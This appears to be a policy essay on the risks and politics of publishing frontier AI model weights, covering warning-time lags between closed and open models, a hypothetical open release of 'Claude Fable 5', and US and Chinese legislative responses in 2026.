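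Amodei doubts that wider access always favours defenders. In a post Anthropic published on 27 July, he wrote that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants tests before release to settle such questions. His example is compatible with the software one, because defenders can repair software much faster than they can vaccinate a population. The level of capability that rules out open release could therefore be lower for biology than for hacking.

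Gomes's most developed objection is that restrictions move development and use to less visible places. Few countries can train a leading model, and he cites a count of only 30 countries with public cloud regions that offer AI chips. If those countries' companies stopped publishing weights, other countries would have to rely on foreign services, smuggled chips or unofficial copies, none of which is easy to inspect.

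His evidence for displacement is mostly indirect. People do evade limits on hardware. In one case, smugglers moved at least $160 million of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools, but those were public services, not restricted weights. Neither finding shows how many developers would continue in secret under a release threshold. The objection is stronger against one country acting alone, because users could download a model published elsewhere.

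Gomes prefers controls built into chips, which could confirm what a computer is running while leaving weights widely available. These controls would take years to reach existing hardware. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access that depend on demonstrated safety, so a developer could share a capable model under conditions without publishing it to everyone.

### A model that is safe to serve but unsafe to publish

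Claude Fable 5 is a useful test of both arguments. Anthropic released it in June 2026 behind guardrails so strict that security researchers complained about them. Suppose the guardrails made it safe enough to serve, and that Anthropic had also published the weights the same day.

All three premises would have applied if Fable 5's weights had been released. Anyone could have removed the refusals that blocked hacking requests, Anthropic could not have disabled the model when the Commerce Department intervened, and no later correction would have reached every copy. This does not imply that Anthropic should have stopped training Fable 5 or using it internally. The model reaches the threshold for withholding weights before it meets the criterion for pausing.

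The risk added by publishing Fable 5 would have depended on the date. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro became the first open model to surpass Fable 5 in general capability on 4 November. Publishing Fable 5 in June would have made that capability openly available nearly five months earlier. Publishing it in December would have added much less risk, except perhaps in fields where Fable 5 was still ahead. The argument about added risk therefore supports delaying publication more than it supports publishing immediately or never publishing.

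The defence argument partly supports publishing, since Hugging Face might have used an unrestricted Fable 5 to investigate the attack. But GLM-5.2, a weaker model, was enough for that job, and Anthropic could give trusted defenders a less restricted version without publishing it. That would work only if Anthropic approved defenders quickly, including those abroad. Displacement is a weaker objection here because Anthropic would keep selling access. It becomes stronger when a government cuts off foreign customers, as happened in June, because an open model is then an obvious alternative.

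### The lag as warning time

When a closed model crosses a dangerous threshold, open models may cross it several months later. AISI already treats this lag in cyber capabilities as time for defenders to prepare, and governments could use the lag in other fields the same way.

If testing takes one month and repairs take two, a lag of four to seven months leaves one to four months to spare. A government could gain more time by testing models when training ends instead of shortly before release. Cloutier and colleagues thought Anthropic might have finished training Mythos almost four months before it released Fable 5. If so, a report at the end of training would have added that much warning. For biology, even eight or ten months would be too short if a defence takes years, so governments would have to prevent the release or prepare before any model reached that level.

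A warning from testing is useful only if someone can act on it. A US test might show that a closed model could help people build a weapon, but the voluntary White House framework would not apply to an equally capable open model, and it has no authority over a developer in Beijing. Özcan and colleagues worry that without advance testing, people may discover only after a model's release that it has crossed a dangerous threshold.

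If the leading companies paused, open models would catch up, and the warning time that their lag provides would disappear. Any capability beyond the level where the leaders stopped would appear first in a follower's model, so governments could not learn of it from an earlier closed model. Governments that had relied on the lag would need to start testing open developers' models before publication by the time those developers caught up.

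### The politics of open weights

Kimi K3 made open weights a major political question in July 2026. Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Reports that the Trump administration was reconsidering a ban on Chinese models had appeared four days earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, but by early August the letter had 235 signatories, including OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

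The letter also defends distillation as a normal technique, though it accepts legal action against unlawful copying. Many of its signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome because they sell chips, host models or build products on them. The closed companies have commercial interests too. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warned that strict scrutiny of open models could help the largest companies keep out competitors.

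Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent holdout. Amodei replied that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thinks banning American businesses from using open models would not affect the attackers he worries about, who are unlikely to be legitimate companies. He wants tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He says testing would have to be global to work.

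US policy has mostly avoided restricting the publication of model weights. A Biden administration export rule covered the weights of advanced closed models but let developers publish open ones without a licence, because officials judged that the benefits outweighed the risks at the time. The Trump administration began to rescind the rule in May 2025, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post with nearly the same title as Gomes's paper. The post adds that American courts have treated code as protected speech, which could make a ban on publishing weights hard to defend.

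Two bills from July 2026 would leave open models largely alone. The FRONTIER Act would turn rules like California's into federal law and add emergency shutdown powers, but it would require full licensing only for companies with very high revenue and AI spending. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large providers to be able to stop a model from running or cut off customers. Zvi notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that nobody can build such a switch into published weights, so the bill in effect exempts open models because they lack the protection it requires. He still supports the bill as a minimum for models that companies control.

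By September, Congress was also advancing a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The concern, as a House report explained in November, was that 60 percent of American requests on OpenRouter in August, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, while American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, found the report vague about security risks but praised its proposal to support American alternatives. If that proposal succeeded, more developers could keep working during a pause by the closed companies, but they would be subject to American law.

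Around the same time, the Treasury and the White House science office discussed a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. NDTV reported that officials hoped to discourage such use without new restrictions, and that it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Disclosure might reduce Chinese developers' business in the United States, but it would not stop them from training or publishing models.

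China's government has so far mainly encouraged open models. Its 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on the unexpected abilities of advanced systems. China also signed the 2025 Paris AI summit declaration, which endorsed open-source AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign it. The House report describes the spread of Chinese models as a strategy to make other countries dependent on them. Amodei nevertheless thinks Beijing might agree to limited cooperation on testing, because a biological weapon built with an open model would also threaten China.
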